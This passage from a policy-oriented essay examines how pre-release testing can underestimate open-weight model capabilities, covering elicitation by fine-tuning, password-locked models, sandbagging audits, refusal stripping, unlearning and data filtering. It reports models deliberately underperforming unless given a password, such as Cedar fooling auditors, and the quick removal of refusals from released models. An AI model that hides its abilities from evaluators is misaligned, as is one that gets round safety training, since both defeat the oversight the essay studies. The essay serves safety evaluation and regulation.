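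The paper explains the two patterns with simplified models of learning. Someone who asks "What is 2 + 2?" might want "4", "a simple addition problem", or "2 × 2". If a model can already give all three answers, training only has to identify which one is wanted, and one example may be enough. Teaching a new capability can take many more. If a task depends on 100 separate facts and each example contains one at random, it takes about 519 examples on average for every fact to appear. Until then, the model still can't answer some questions, and the examples become more useful as fewer facts are missing.

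Most of the measurements are in *Bits That Count*, a 2026 ICML paper. It reports that revealing an ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level, in many cases a few bits from a single example. The tasks included arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. The best evidence that the patterns track prior ability comes from an experiment in which researchers first taught a model a skill, such as multiplication, so they knew it was latent when they took the measurements. According to a preview of the results in the EDL paper, the later training showed the pattern for revealing and needed about 10 to 100 times less information.

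None of these tasks was hazardous, and the measure has other limitations for regulatory use. The number it gives depends on the training method, so two laboratories could get different results from the same model and examples by using different training settings. The rule would have to specify the method, or a developer could pick whichever gave a convenient result. The definition also covers only supervised fine-tuning, in which each example comes with a correct answer. Extending it to reinforcement learning needs more work, according to the paper.

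Answer formats can also mislead. A model learning to write "The answer is X" improves very fast at first, and this early improvement looks like a revealed ability even if the model has yet to learn the hard part of the task. The paper's remedy is to count only the part of the output that contains the answer. In M's case, this would help separate learning what scores well on the test from learning the subject.

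A bigger worry for safety is that the measure averages over all questions. Suppose training teaches M a rule that applies to only 1% of questions and saves 2 bits on each. The average saving is 0.02 bits per question, or at most about 20 bits over 1,000 examples. Someone looking at the total might conclude that M had learned almost nothing, even though it has gone from guessing to certainty on that 1%. The small total is not reassuring if those questions are about the one difficult step in making a weapon.

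### Facts a model can sometimes produce

Specialist facts are easier to study than skills because each fact can be checked separately as right or wrong. In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, the researchers asked Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for the code of each medical term 50 times before fine-tuning, at a setting that lets the answers vary. They counted a code as latent knowledge if the model gave it correctly at least once. Then they fine-tuned the model and checked its most probable answer after each of 20 passes through the training data.

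At the start, the model got 2.8% of 800 codes right. After 20 passes, it had learned 71.9%. Codes it had latent knowledge of took 2.9 passes on average to learn, and the others took 11.4. By the end, it had learned 98.4% of the first group and 69.7% of the second. So latent knowledge made learning much faster, but the model also learned most of the codes it had never produced in 50 tries.

The researchers then looked at facts that were absent from the training data. They fine-tuned the model on 400 terms from the Gene Ontology, a vocabulary for what genes do, and held back another 400. The model was wrong about 379 of the held-back terms at first, but over the 20 passes it came to give the right code for 22 of them, or 5.8%. At any given point in training, the model was nearly 14 times as likely to start getting a term right if the term's code had turned up in the earlier sampling. The estimate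 is rough because there were so few cases, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 4 to 43.

These 22 are unusually good candidates for knowledge that fine-tuning revealed. The codes are more or less arbitrary numbers, so a model can't work out the code for one term from the codes for others. Apart from lucky guesses, the right answers must have come from pre-training. But fine-tuning also disrupted what the model already knew. Of the 43 Gene Ontology codes it had right at the start, it got 24 wrong at some point during training. Some of the 22 may therefore be facts that happened to become the model's top answer for a while as its weights shifted.

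Sampling a model 50 times takes little compute and could help a regulator sort the facts in a training set into those the model partly has and those it seems to lack. But it can't prove that a fact is missing, because a model that gives the right code once in a hundred tries still has a 61% chance of giving no right answer in 50 samples. The study also covers only one model, one set of training choices and one sort of fact, and according to the paper, the approach doesn't extend easily to reasoning or multi-step tool use.

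### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

Much of models' recent improvement in mathematics and programming has come from reinforcement learning, which requires a way to check the model's solutions but no worked solutions written in advance. Researchers disagree about whether this training enables a model to solve more problems or only makes it more likely to reach solutions it could already have found.

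The usual tool in this argument is a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is right. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

A model that solves a problem on 2% of attempts has a pass@1 of 2%, but its pass@64, the chance that at least one of 64 attempts succeeds, is about 73%. If reinforcement learning then raises its success rate to 50%, it will score much higher on an ordinary test with one attempt per problem, though the original model would usually have found the answer within 64 attempts.

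Training can even lower the score when a model gets many attempts. Suppose the original model solves each of ten problems 5% of the time, so its pass@1 is 5% and its pass@64 is about 96%. The trained model solves seven of them 90% of the time but never solves the other three, because it has stopped trying unusual approaches. Training has therefore raised pass@1 to 63% but lowered pass@64 to 70%. Results like these would suggest that training made the model use some of its existing solutions more often without teaching it new ones.

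Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026) also hold, citing earlier studies, that reinforcement learning adds no new knowledge or reasoning ability but pushes the model towards a narrow range of correct outputs. Their experiment gives this claim some indirect support. They measured how post-training had changed the internal activity of a model with 4 billion parameters, converted that change to fit a related model with 14 billion, and applied it while the larger model was running. The larger model's score on a mathematics test rose from 61.1% to 71.3% without further training, compared with 67.8% for its post-trained version.

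An adjustment this simple is unlikely to contain much mathematics, so the larger model must already have had most of what it needed. But the experiment doesn't show that reinforcement learning can never add anything, because it used a benchmark on which the untrained model was already right most of the time, and the adjustment itself came from another model's post-training.

Some researchers use the gap between a model's success rate on one attempt and on many as a direct estimate of its latent ability. *TeachBench* (2026), a test of how well one language model can teach another, compares the student model's pass@1 (success on one attempt) with its pass@64 (at least one success in 64 attempts). The best teacher raised the student's pass@1 by 7.63 points. *TeachBench* concludes that teaching mainly unlocks potential the student already has. But the student's pass@64 was close to the maximum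 before any lesson, so it could hardly have risen even if the teacher had conveyed a great deal of new knowledge.

There are better reasons to doubt that a high pass@k shows ability. On a question with four options, 64 random guesses will almost certainly include the right one. Even where guessing is hopeless, a language model gives at least a tiny probability to nearly every possible text, so with enough attempts it would write almost any solution. By that standard every model can do almost everything, which is the triviality problem again. A definition of latent ability based on pass@k therefore needs a maximum *k*, just as one based on cost needs a maximum cost.

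How reinforcement learning works can support either answer. It can only reward solutions that the model produces, so it needs some initial success, which favours the view that it sharpens existing abilities. But it runs for many rounds, each starting from the model the previous round produced, so a program that the original model would have written once in a billion attempts may be well within reach after the fiftieth round. Whether to call the ability new is partly a choice of words. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* would treat such a rare success as practically impossible for the original model, provided its probability bound is set above one in a billion.

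For M, it again matters whether a misuser could check many attempts. If each check takes weeks in a laboratory, reinforcement learning that made a rare solution common would greatly increase the danger, even if it added no knowledge.

### Mixed cases and cheap lessons

An open-weight model can also gain abilities by training on a stronger model's outputs. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs*, by Kaunismaa, Hughes and colleagues, reports this for four open models. In such a case, the weaker model's developer supplied the starting point, but part of the added ability came from the stronger model.

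Researchers draw the line between latent and absent capabilities in different places. Balasubramanian and colleagues call a capability latent if prompting or an adjustment to the model's internal activity can bring it out, and absent if the model needs explicit training to acquire it. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* uses fine-tuning to bring out latent capabilities. M took a thousand training examples to go from 41 to 58, so the capability behind those extra 17 marks might count as absent under the first definition and latent under the second, even if everyone agrees on the measurements.

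A tester could try to work out how many of the 17 marks depended on facts that seemed new to M by sampling M many times before training, removing from the thousand examples every fact that M never produces, and fine-tuning M on the rest. If M still reached 53, it would be reasonable to say that 12 of the marks didn't depend on those facts and the other 5 did.

But there may be more than one way to make a division like this. Suppose a question requires a calculation that M can do and a figure that M has never seen. M gets the mark only if it has the figure, and another model that had the figure but couldn't do the calculation would get nothing. Because the mark depends on both, there is no fact about what share of it M had before fine-tuning. Such questions are probably common in any specialist field, where most of the work is applying general skill to particular data.

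The more important limit is that this distinction is an imperfect guide to danger. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* suggests that people with few resources may be able to reach a latent capability, while a missing one presents a higher and more predictable barrier. This is plausible as a general tendency, but the barrier is a quantity of information, which can sometimes be obtained for very little money. In the invented table, Model B took in 3,000 bits, or 375 bytes. Its 10,000 training examples might cost a fortune if experts had to write them, or nothing if someone had already put them online. Revealing a latent capability can also be expensive if it takes a long search to find the prompt or the few examples that work.

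A second model, N, might also go from 41 to 58 with $1,000 of fine-tuning. If all of M's improvement was revealed and all of N's was taught, someone who wants to misuse a model would still have no reason to prefer either. Apart from the question of responsibility, the difference could matter for what a developer can do about the risk. Leaving hazardous texts out of pre-training might remove the source of M's extra marks, but it would not affect N's, because N learned none of that material in pre-training.

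## How much can a test before release miss?

The figures in Model M's table come from one team of testers. Another team might have picked a better thousand examples for the same money and reached 63 instead of 58, which would have put M over the threshold of 60. A regulator needs some idea of how much higher M could score with a better team, or with the same team two years later.

### Why a score is a lower bound

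If M scores 58 in testing, it can reach at least 58, leaving aside lucky guesses and answers that leaked into its training data. The score doesn't show whether M can reach 63. To show that it can't, testers would have to rule out every prompt, tool and training set they didn't try.

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues explain in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) that if a model counts as having an ability whenever some reasonable prompt brings it out, it is hard to show that the model lacks the ability, because an untried prompt might work. They cite a finding that some language models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated, a detail not every tester would think to vary.

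Published tests often stop well short of what a determined user would try. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) compares the settings of seven earlier cyber tests. Five gave the model 3 to 30 attempts, and none let it train on its own successes. Wei and colleagues recommend that testers at least raise the number of attempts until the score stops improving, and show that it has stopped.

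Some developers don't report how they tried to elicit their models' capabilities. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, compared what eight developers had disclosed about elicitation. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each described several methods, such as tools, scaffolding and repeated attempts. The institute recorded "Not Mentioned" for Meta's Llama 4, xAI's Grok-4, DeepSeek's R1, Z.ai's GLM-4.6 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. Three of those five (Llama 4, R1 and GLM-4.6) are open-weight models. Their developers may have done more than they reported, but outsiders can't tell how much more capable the models are than their scores suggest.

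### Abilities hidden on purpose

To measure how much elicitation misses, researchers need a model whose real ability they already know. Greenblatt and colleagues made such models by training a capable model to answer well only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. In the programming experiments, a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters imitated one with 1 billion. The password was usually the sentence "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!", and the training included wrong passwords so that only the right one would work. The researchers then tried to recover the ability without the password and compared the resulting score with the model's score when given the password.

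Worked examples in the prompt and simple jailbreaks (prompts meant to get round a model's training) helped only if they contained something very close to the password. Fine-tuning worked far better. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving mathematics problems, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a model can learn so little from a one-letter answer. Demonstrations from one subject often unlocked other subjects too, even when the researchers had locked each with a different password.

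An ability that returns after one demonstration is one of the clearest possible cases of a suppressed capability. Testers who fine-tune the model will usually find the ability, and so will people who download the model.

Recovery was worse in some conditions, though:

- When the demonstrations came from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked models did better than Llama 7B but often remained far below their real ability, however many demonstrations they got.
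- When the task was to explain what was wrong with a piece of code, good demonstrations never brought the score up to the level the password gave. The researchers think the model couldn't imitate them well.
- Reinforcement learning worked only if the locked model sometimes got answers right. A model imitating one that was hopeless at mathematics gave the training almost nothing to reward.
- Training on a subject that the researchers hadn't locked did little to unlock the ones they had.

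Weak demonstrations are probably the biggest worry for hazardous subjects. Testers who want expert-level work from a model may need expert-level examples, which they may not have, particularly if the model is better than the people writing the examples. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that Anthropic tested Claude 3's weapons-related and cyber abilities by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. They say their own results with Llama 7B weaken the conclusions one can draw from such a test.

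Their models may also be easier to unlock than a model with a naturally hidden ability, because the researchers deliberately trained the strong behaviour into them. When they trained small models from scratch with the lock in place, unlocking took two to four times as much data, which was still a fairly small amount.

Abilities can become hidden without anyone intending it. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) describes models that learned to reason by training repeatedly on the same solutions, then stopped reasoning properly after later fine-tuning. A few training updates on examples of reasoning restored the ability, even when the examples contained almost no mathematics. Making the models start reasoning didn't restore it, because they often stopped after a few lines or got stuck in loops. A tester who used only prompts would have recorded the ability as missing.

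### Can auditors tell when a model is holding back?

Greenblatt and colleagues, and later Hofstätter and colleagues in *The Elicitation Game* (2025), studied whether testers could recover abilities from locked models. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the research organisation FAR.AI studied whether auditors could pick out the locked models without being told which they were.

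One team prepared five models. Two of them, Cedar and Oak, underperformed unless they received a password. The other three were honest but had distracting quirks, such as switching languages halfway through an answer. A second team of three or four people had 160 person-hours to find the underperformers without training the models. They classified only Oak correctly. They also suspected all three honest models, and they wrote that Cedar was the only one fit to deploy. Cedar had learned to imitate a real, smaller model, so its mistakes looked like those of a weak model.

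The auditors then had another 80 person-hours, and this time they could fine-tune the models. They caught Cedar and cleared one honest model, but lost confidence in their correct verdict on Oak. They finished with two of the five models right, slightly below the 2.5 expected from random guessing.

Fine-tuning worked much better than that score suggests. Training on one correct demonstration from the relevant test restored the full performance of both Cedar and Oak, and the auditors missed Oak largely because they ran out of time to try fine-tuning on the hacking exercises where it underperformed. Demonstrations from other tests didn't work, so testers have to know which abilities to check. Fine-tuning also sometimes raised the scores of honest models, so a rise didn't prove that a model had been holding back.

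A regulator setting a threshold may not need to know whether M underperformed deliberately or misunderstood the task. If one demonstration raises M's score from 41 to 50, people who download M can get the higher score in either case, so the regulator can use it. Taylor and colleagues similarly recommend that, in the short term, developers remove possible sandbagging by training models on the kind of task used in the test. They warn that abilities may be easier to elicit from password-locked models than from models that hide them for reasons of their own, and that ten models (counting a practice game) and one team of auditors are too few to give reliable rates.

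Detection methods that need fewer resources have a similar blind spot to the auditors'. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) tests a method that flags unusual patterns of answers, such as a model failing questions that are easy for similar models. At a setting that wrongly flagged 10% of ordinary models, the method flagged 28 of 31 runs in which a model underperformed on selected questions. It flagged only 11 of 31 in which the model underperformed evenly across the whole test, since that pattern looks like a weak model's. The test wasn't blind, and the questions came from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, so it isn't clear how well the method would work on a test of skill.

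A tester can also ask the model whether it underperforms. *Did you lie?* (2026) put 11 yes-or-no questions about underperformance to several models. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an ordinary open-weight model, wrongly answered yes to three of them, including whether it imitates a weaker model on evaluations and whether it underperforms on hacking exercises when it has tools. Cedar and Oak, which Taylor and colleagues had built from the same model, do behave in these ways, but a yes from either would have been poor evidence of it because the ordinary model also answered yes. Three other open-weight models answered all 11 questions correctly.

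### Who the testers stand in for

Testers can set a rough upper bound on what misusers could get out of a model without trying everything, as long as they have at least as much skill, time, money and equipment as the misusers. Whatever these testers fail to get out of the model, the misusers will probably fail to get out of it too. For instance, a hundred full-time contractors may well put in more work than all the lone terrorists likely to attempt the same thing, and most of the contractors will be better at it.

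The contractors can't find as much as everyone who does research on open models. The argument could still hold, because lone attackers mostly depend on published methods, which the contractors can also read. But it requires someone to repeat the test as methods improve. The developer of a closed model can do this and restrict the model if the new score is too high. The developer of an open-weight model can also repeat the test, but can't restrict the copies that other people already have.

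A single test before an open release therefore has to cover what anyone working on the model could achieve for as long as copies exist, including with methods not yet invented. A developer can act as the attacker, as OpenAI did before releasing gpt-oss, but it can't hire everyone who will later work on the model, and it can use only the methods available at the time.

A lone attacker can also download versions of M that others have improved, so the testers need to match the most capable group that might modify M and share the result. This is a much higher standard than matching the attacker. Testers may still be able to meet it for a small model that few people care about, but it would be surprising if any developer could confidently claim to have met it for a popular one.

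AI systems might eventually make this kind of work cheap for both sides. *PostTrainBench* (2026) had AI agents post-train base models. The best agent raised scores on a test of calling software functions from 1.5% to 75.9%. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions with four options, almost all the resulting models scored below the 25% expected from guessing, and on competition mathematics they reached only about 5%. The agents seem to have been good at getting a model to produce the right format but bad at drawing out harder abilities. These results are from March 2026, and newer agents may well do better.

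### Methods that arrive after release

Even perfect elicitation on release day wouldn't cover later inventions. An early attempt to measure their effect came from Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They collected published results for techniques such as web browsing, worked examples in prompts, and choosing the best of many answers. Because a gain of five points can mean a lot on one test and little on another, they converted each gain into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. This is how many times more computing the original training would have needed to produce the same improvement:

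compute-equivalent gain = C′ ÷ C

Here C is the computing used to train the model, and C′ is the computing needed to train a model that does equally well without the technique.

Chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its reasoning step by step, is a simple example. Google trained PaLM models of several sizes on the same amount of text, so the computing used was proportional to the number of parameters. On a set of mathematical word problems, using chain-of-thought prompting with the 62-billion-parameter model improved results more than switching to the 540-billion-parameter model did. The compute-equivalent gain was therefore about 9 (540 ÷ 62), and the prompting required no training.

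Most of the techniques they surveyed improved performance as much as multiplying the training computing by more than 5, and some by more than 20. Fine-tuning, where a technique needed it, typically took less than 1% of the computing used for the original training. But the gains varied widely by task. Teaching one model to use tools was equivalent to more than 20 times the training computing on factual and mathematical questions, but it didn't help with translation, although one of the tools was a translator. When extra training hardly helps with a task, this measure also makes even a modest improvement look enormous. One estimate was 1.2 million, and they accept that some of their figures seem implausibly high. They did no experiments of their own, and they found smaller gains from chain-of-thought prompting when they used data from newer models.

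More recent studies have directly measured how much a released model's score can be raised. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model that scored 26.7% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong school students. They fine-tuned it on 1,000 problems with worked reasoning, which raised its score to 50.0%. Making the model reason for longer before answering raised the score to 56.7%, after which the gains flattened out. The fine-tuning took 26 minutes on 16 high-end chips, or about 7 chip-hours, which would cost roughly $31 at the price Wei and colleagues use for the same type of chip.

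The $31 does not cover the work of choosing the thousand training examples. Muennighoff and colleagues selected them from a pool of 59,000 for quality, difficulty and variety. Models trained on a thousand examples chosen less carefully scored around 30% lower on AIME, while training on the whole pool was not much better than using the selected thousand. Two teams with the same budget could therefore have reported very different abilities for the same weights.

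A release-day test would not have found the 56.7% just by giving the original model more attempts. When the researchers ran it up to 64 times on each problem and took the most common answer, it still scored below the fine-tuned version. *Beyond Compression* (2026) reports a related pattern. On easier competition problems, post-training mostly reduced the number of attempts needed to find correct answers, and the original model could find nearly all of them given enough attempts. On the harder AIME problems, post-training raised the share of problems the model could solve given many attempts. If dangerous tasks are like the harder problems, giving a model many attempts before release is a poor way to estimate what it could do after further training.

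*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) takes the s1 result to show that the ability to reason was latent in the pre-trained weights. This is plausible, since the researchers' grader marked only 53.6% of the thousand solutions correct, and a model is unlikely to have learned much new mathematics from them. But the solutions came from one of Google's Gemini models, which was better at reasoning than Qwen2.5. A tester would have needed access to a model like that, and would have needed to know that training on a thousand of its solutions would work. The researchers later did the same with solutions from DeepSeek R1, as *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) recounts, and they describe the resulting model as better. R1 is an open-weight model, so the supply of teacher models also improved after Qwen2.5's release.

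Wei and colleagues excluded all outside help so that any improvement would clearly come from the model. They used a coding version of the same Qwen model on 36 hacking exercises from a competition for high-school students. The model solved 58% of them in a single attempt. With 8 chip-hours, costing less than $36, they raised that rate by more than 40%, which implies a rate above 81%. The comparison favors the higher figure, which allows repeated attempts while the baseline doesn't. Attackers can often retry, for instance when they have their own copy of the target program, but not when a few failures lock them out. The gains were smaller when retries weren't possible, and in both situations they diminished as spending rose.

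### How large a safety margin would have to be

Davidson and colleagues conclude that regulators and developers should treat a measured capability as a lower bound and apply a safety margin, which they call a buffer. Their example is Anthropic's 2023 policy, which counted a task as passed if the model succeeded 10% of the time. That threshold is less cautious than it sounds, because part of the buffer only covers repeated attempts. A model with a 10% success rate has a 52% chance of succeeding at least once in seven independent attempts.

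The s1 results allow a rough estimate of what a margin would need to cover. Since a model that already scores 84% can't gain 30 points, it makes more sense to look at the share of its errors that the new methods removed. Suppose that later methods remove the same share of errors on M's test. A model that scores S today would then reach

S + f × (100 − S)

where f is the share removed. The last two columns give the highest whole-number score that would stay below M's threshold of 60, and the margin this implies.

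| Test used for s1 | As released | After fine-tuning and longer reasoning | Errors removed | Highest score that stays below 60 | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (science) | 49.0 | 59.6 | 21% | 49 | 11 |
| AIME (mathematics) | 26.7 | 56.7 | 41% | 32 | 28 |
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 84.0 | 93.0 | 56% | 8 | 52 |

The same weights and methods give margins of 11 to 52 points. With the largest margin, M would fail at 12, before anyone had removed its refusals. A regulator can't sensibly apply a margin from one test to another.

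The science figure is probably the best guide to M, whose test mostly covers specialist knowledge. But 11 points is likely too many for a model that testers have already fine-tuned, because the Qwen2.5 scores in the table start from the model as released. If M's testers had used the best methods available and shown that its score had levelled off at 58, that score would already include much of the improvement in the table. Regulators therefore have a reason to offer a smaller margin to developers who test more thoroughly. Still, two points is very little room, and the five-point margin suggested earlier would pass a model at 54, which would reach about 64 if later methods removed 21% of its errors.

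Davidson and colleagues think developers may need a smaller buffer if they monitor how people use a model and can stop dangerous improvements. Developers can't do this with open weights, so the buffer should be larger for an open-weight model than for a closed one with the same score.

The margin also has to cover a longer time. If 41 had been the best score testers could get from M, and new methods removed a tenth of its remaining errors each year (an invented rate), M would score about 47 after one year, 52 after two, 57 after three and 61 after four. It would pass a rule that covered two years and fail one that covered four. Copies of M may last indefinitely, but the margin doesn't have to cover all that time, because people will eventually be able to get the same ability from other models, and M's marginal risk will then be small. How soon that happens depends on what other developers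 release, which testers can't learn by testing M.

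## Can a capability be taken out of the weights for good?

If M's developer could remove its hazardous knowledge, M would need a smaller safety margin, because later methods would have less to draw out. Developers can train a model to refuse hazardous requests, forget the knowledge, or resist retraining, or they can filter the knowledge out of its training data. Refusals are the cheapest to undo and data filtering is the most expensive, but one of the longest published attempts to undo filtering still used only a few hundred dollars' worth of computing.

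### Refusals

In May 2026 the Financial Times removed the refusals from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, without specialist hardware, according to The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*. The altered model answered questions that the original had refused. The creator of the software it used said he had done the same to Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. Google called this "a known technical challenge facing all open models" and said it evaluates its models before launch.

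Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models altered by the same technique, up from about 600 in 2024, according to WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*. The software's creator says people have used it to make more than 3,500 models, which have been downloaded 13 million times in total. These figures are his own, and the download count may include repeat downloads by the same person.

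The Financial Times test showed only that the altered model would answer, and its answers may have been wrong. But if the model has the knowledge, refusal training does almost nothing to keep that knowledge from people who have the weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' inner workings, reaches the same conclusion as Jain and colleagues, that safety training often leaves an ability intact and only puts a wrapper over it.

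### Unlearning

Unlearning is training that aims to make a model forget particular material while keeping its other abilities. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for unlearning, divides the methods into two families. Some change the weights, for instance by training the model to give unwanted texts a lower probability or to reply that it doesn't know. Others leave the weights unchanged and intervene while the model runs. Like a separate filter, these offer little protection once the weights are public.

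Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give a strict definition of removal. Suppose a model has unlearned the year in which the World Health Organization was founded, 1948. If the information is really gone, the weights should be no different from what they would have been if the right answer had been 1949. In symbols,

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Here θ stands for the original weights, U(θ) for the weights after unlearning, and Y for the correct answer. I is mutual information, which measures how much you can learn about one variable from another. The definition covers only facts that nobody could guess from other knowledge.

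Nobody can directly measure how much information remains in a large model's weights after unlearning, so Deeb and Roger estimate it by retraining. In one experiment, they made a model unlearn the dates of twentieth-century events, retrained it on four-fifths of the dates, and tested it on the remaining fifth. Knowing when one event happened is little help in dating another, so if the model recovers dates that the retraining left out, they must still have been in its weights after the unlearning. Each run used 628 facts for retraining and 157 for testing, mostly with the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. They set the strength of the unlearning so that the model lost no more than 5% of its accuracy on other material.

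After each of three unlearning methods, retraining recovered at least 88% of the model's original accuracy on facts it had learned in pre-training. The questions were multiple-choice, so some of that accuracy comes from guessing. If the original model scored 60% on questions with four options, a model that had forgotten everything would still score about 25%, or 42% of the original score. In this hypothetical case, recovering 88% means scoring about 53%, which is four-fifths of the way from guessing back to the original score. So the methods had mostly hidden the knowledge rather than removed it.

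Deeb and Roger also compared facts learned in pre-training with facts they had added by fine-tuning. The results suggest that unlearning is more robust for the added facts, so a developer who tests a method only on added facts may overestimate how well it would work on M.

### Training a model to resist retraining

In tamper-resistant training, the developer simulates an attacker's fine-tuning and adjusts the weights so that the fine-tuning fails. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Tamirisa and colleagues claimed their method was the first to withstand the rigorous tests they considered. They used it to restrict weapons knowledge and to preserve refusals, and hoped it would help developers of open-weight models comply with regulation. A related idea is the self-destructing model, which is meant to lose its general usefulness if someone trains it for harm.

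Other teams had less success with these methods. Qi and colleagues (2024) caution against relying on them too heavily in their current state in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. According to *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), Qi's team and Che and colleagues (2025) found that Tamirisa's method resisted fine-tuning poorly and made models less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks.

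Casper and colleagues describe this as a general pattern. Researchers who introduce a defence often report that it withstands fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples, but when other teams test these defences, even the best hold for only several hundred steps. The two figures are closer than they look, because a step is one update to the weights and usually uses a batch of examples. At 16 examples per step, 300 steps would use 4,800 examples. Defences that hold for longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

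Resisting fine-tuning isn't enough, either. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) tested Tamirisa's method and a self-destructing model against attacks that involve no fine-tuning. The attacks succeeded between 16% and 96% of the time, depending on the model and the set of harmful requests. The paper concludes that the defences make models safer but leave harmful knowledge from pre-training in place. It proposes a defence that includes one of these attacks in its training, which other teams will also have to test. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* likewise argues that fine-tuning is an incomplete test, because people who run a model themselves may have easier ways to change its behaviour.

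*TamperBench* (2026) tried to standardise such comparisons by subjecting 21 open-weight models to nine kinds of tampering. Current defences added after pre-training were largely unsuccessful. Base models and their post-trained versions seemed to differ in how well they resisted tampering, but the difference went one way for Llama 3 and the other way for Qwen3, so the results offer no simple rule about which models to worry about.

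### Leaving the knowledge out of the training data

Fine-tuning cannot reveal something a model never learned in pre-training. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They filtered out text related to biological weapons. For safety, they measured the result with fairly harmless questions that serve as a proxy for dangerous knowledge.

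Their filter had two stages:

1. A simple search flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of specialist words. It cleared more than 90% of documents straight away.
2. A small language model, trained on examples that experts had labelled, read the flagged documents and decided which to remove.

The strong filter skipped the second stage and removed every document the search had flagged, or 8.42% of the pre-training documents. The weak filter did the same for most of the training but used both stages for the final 50 billion tokens, where it removed about half as many documents. The two-stage filter used less than 1% as much computing as the training.

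Always choosing the longest answer gives a score of 46% on the standard test, a set of four-option questions called WMDP-Bio, so the researchers dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version in which the model judges each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version. On the multiple-choice version, they scored below the unfiltered model but above models treated with circuit breaking, an unlearning method that disrupts a model's internal activity on harmful text. The filtered models showed no overall loss of ability outside biology on standard tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

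Filtering held up better than the other safeguards when O'Brien and colleagues tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models for about 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of text about the filtered subjects. They report that filtering improved resistance by more than a factor of ten over existing post-training methods. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, but didn't improve the filtered models' scores on the hazardous subjects. Most people who fine-tune open-weight models have no interest in weapons, but they could remove a safeguard such as circuit breaking by accident.

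O'Brien and colleagues also tried training models on false information about biological threats, but this didn't work. It made the models slightly slower to learn the real facts in later fine-tuning, but often raised their scores on the hazardous questions. The researchers suspect that the false documents still taught the models enough about the subject to guess better.

These results come from weak models. The researchers stopped training when the unfiltered model passed 50% on WMDP-Bio, and none of the models had the usual training as an assistant. The WMDP-Bio questions test factual knowledge, which is only part of what someone would need to make a weapon. O'Brien and colleagues also acknowledge that other attacks might have recovered more.

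In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents. Small passages can matter, since GPT-2, an early language model, picked up basic French from phrases quoted in English documents. A filter that can only keep or discard whole documents will either miss such passages or throw away a lot of harmless text. Because their models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too weak to show dangerous abilities, Rathi and Radford filtered out medicine instead. The largest filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Removing individual words made them slightly worse at biology but had no noticeable effect on other subjects.

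Rathi and Radford report that this filtering slowed the learning of medicine by a factor of 7,000, meaning that a model trained on unfiltered text would have reached the same poor level with one seven-thousandth of the computing. A regulator can't use this figure to estimate how much training would restore the knowledge, because an attacker would train on medical text. To measure that, Rathi and Radford fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it matched the unfiltered model. A model trained without the medical words needed 13 times as much text as one that had unlearned medicine.

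However, a model trained with whole medical documents filtered out needed only 1.5 times as much text as the unlearned model. O'Brien and colleagues, who also filtered whole documents, found a much larger advantage for filtering. The studies differ in subject, model size and measure of success, so it isn't clear which result would hold for a large modern model. Rathi and Radford found that filtering's advantage over unlearning grew with model size, but their largest model is tiny by current standards.

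Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago objects in The Irish Times that filtering could make models "naive", unable to recognise when someone is using them for harm. Rathi and Radford's results on this are mixed. After refusal training, the model that had never seen the medical words refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, but the model trained without the medical documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. The objection is a minor concern for open-weight models, since people can remove the refusals.

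Filtering now has fairly broad support. The *Singapore Consensus*, a statement of research priorities (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), describes the curation and filtering of training data as "currently the safeguard hardest to strip out after release". It still lists effective unlearning as something for researchers to develop.

### What filtering can't prevent

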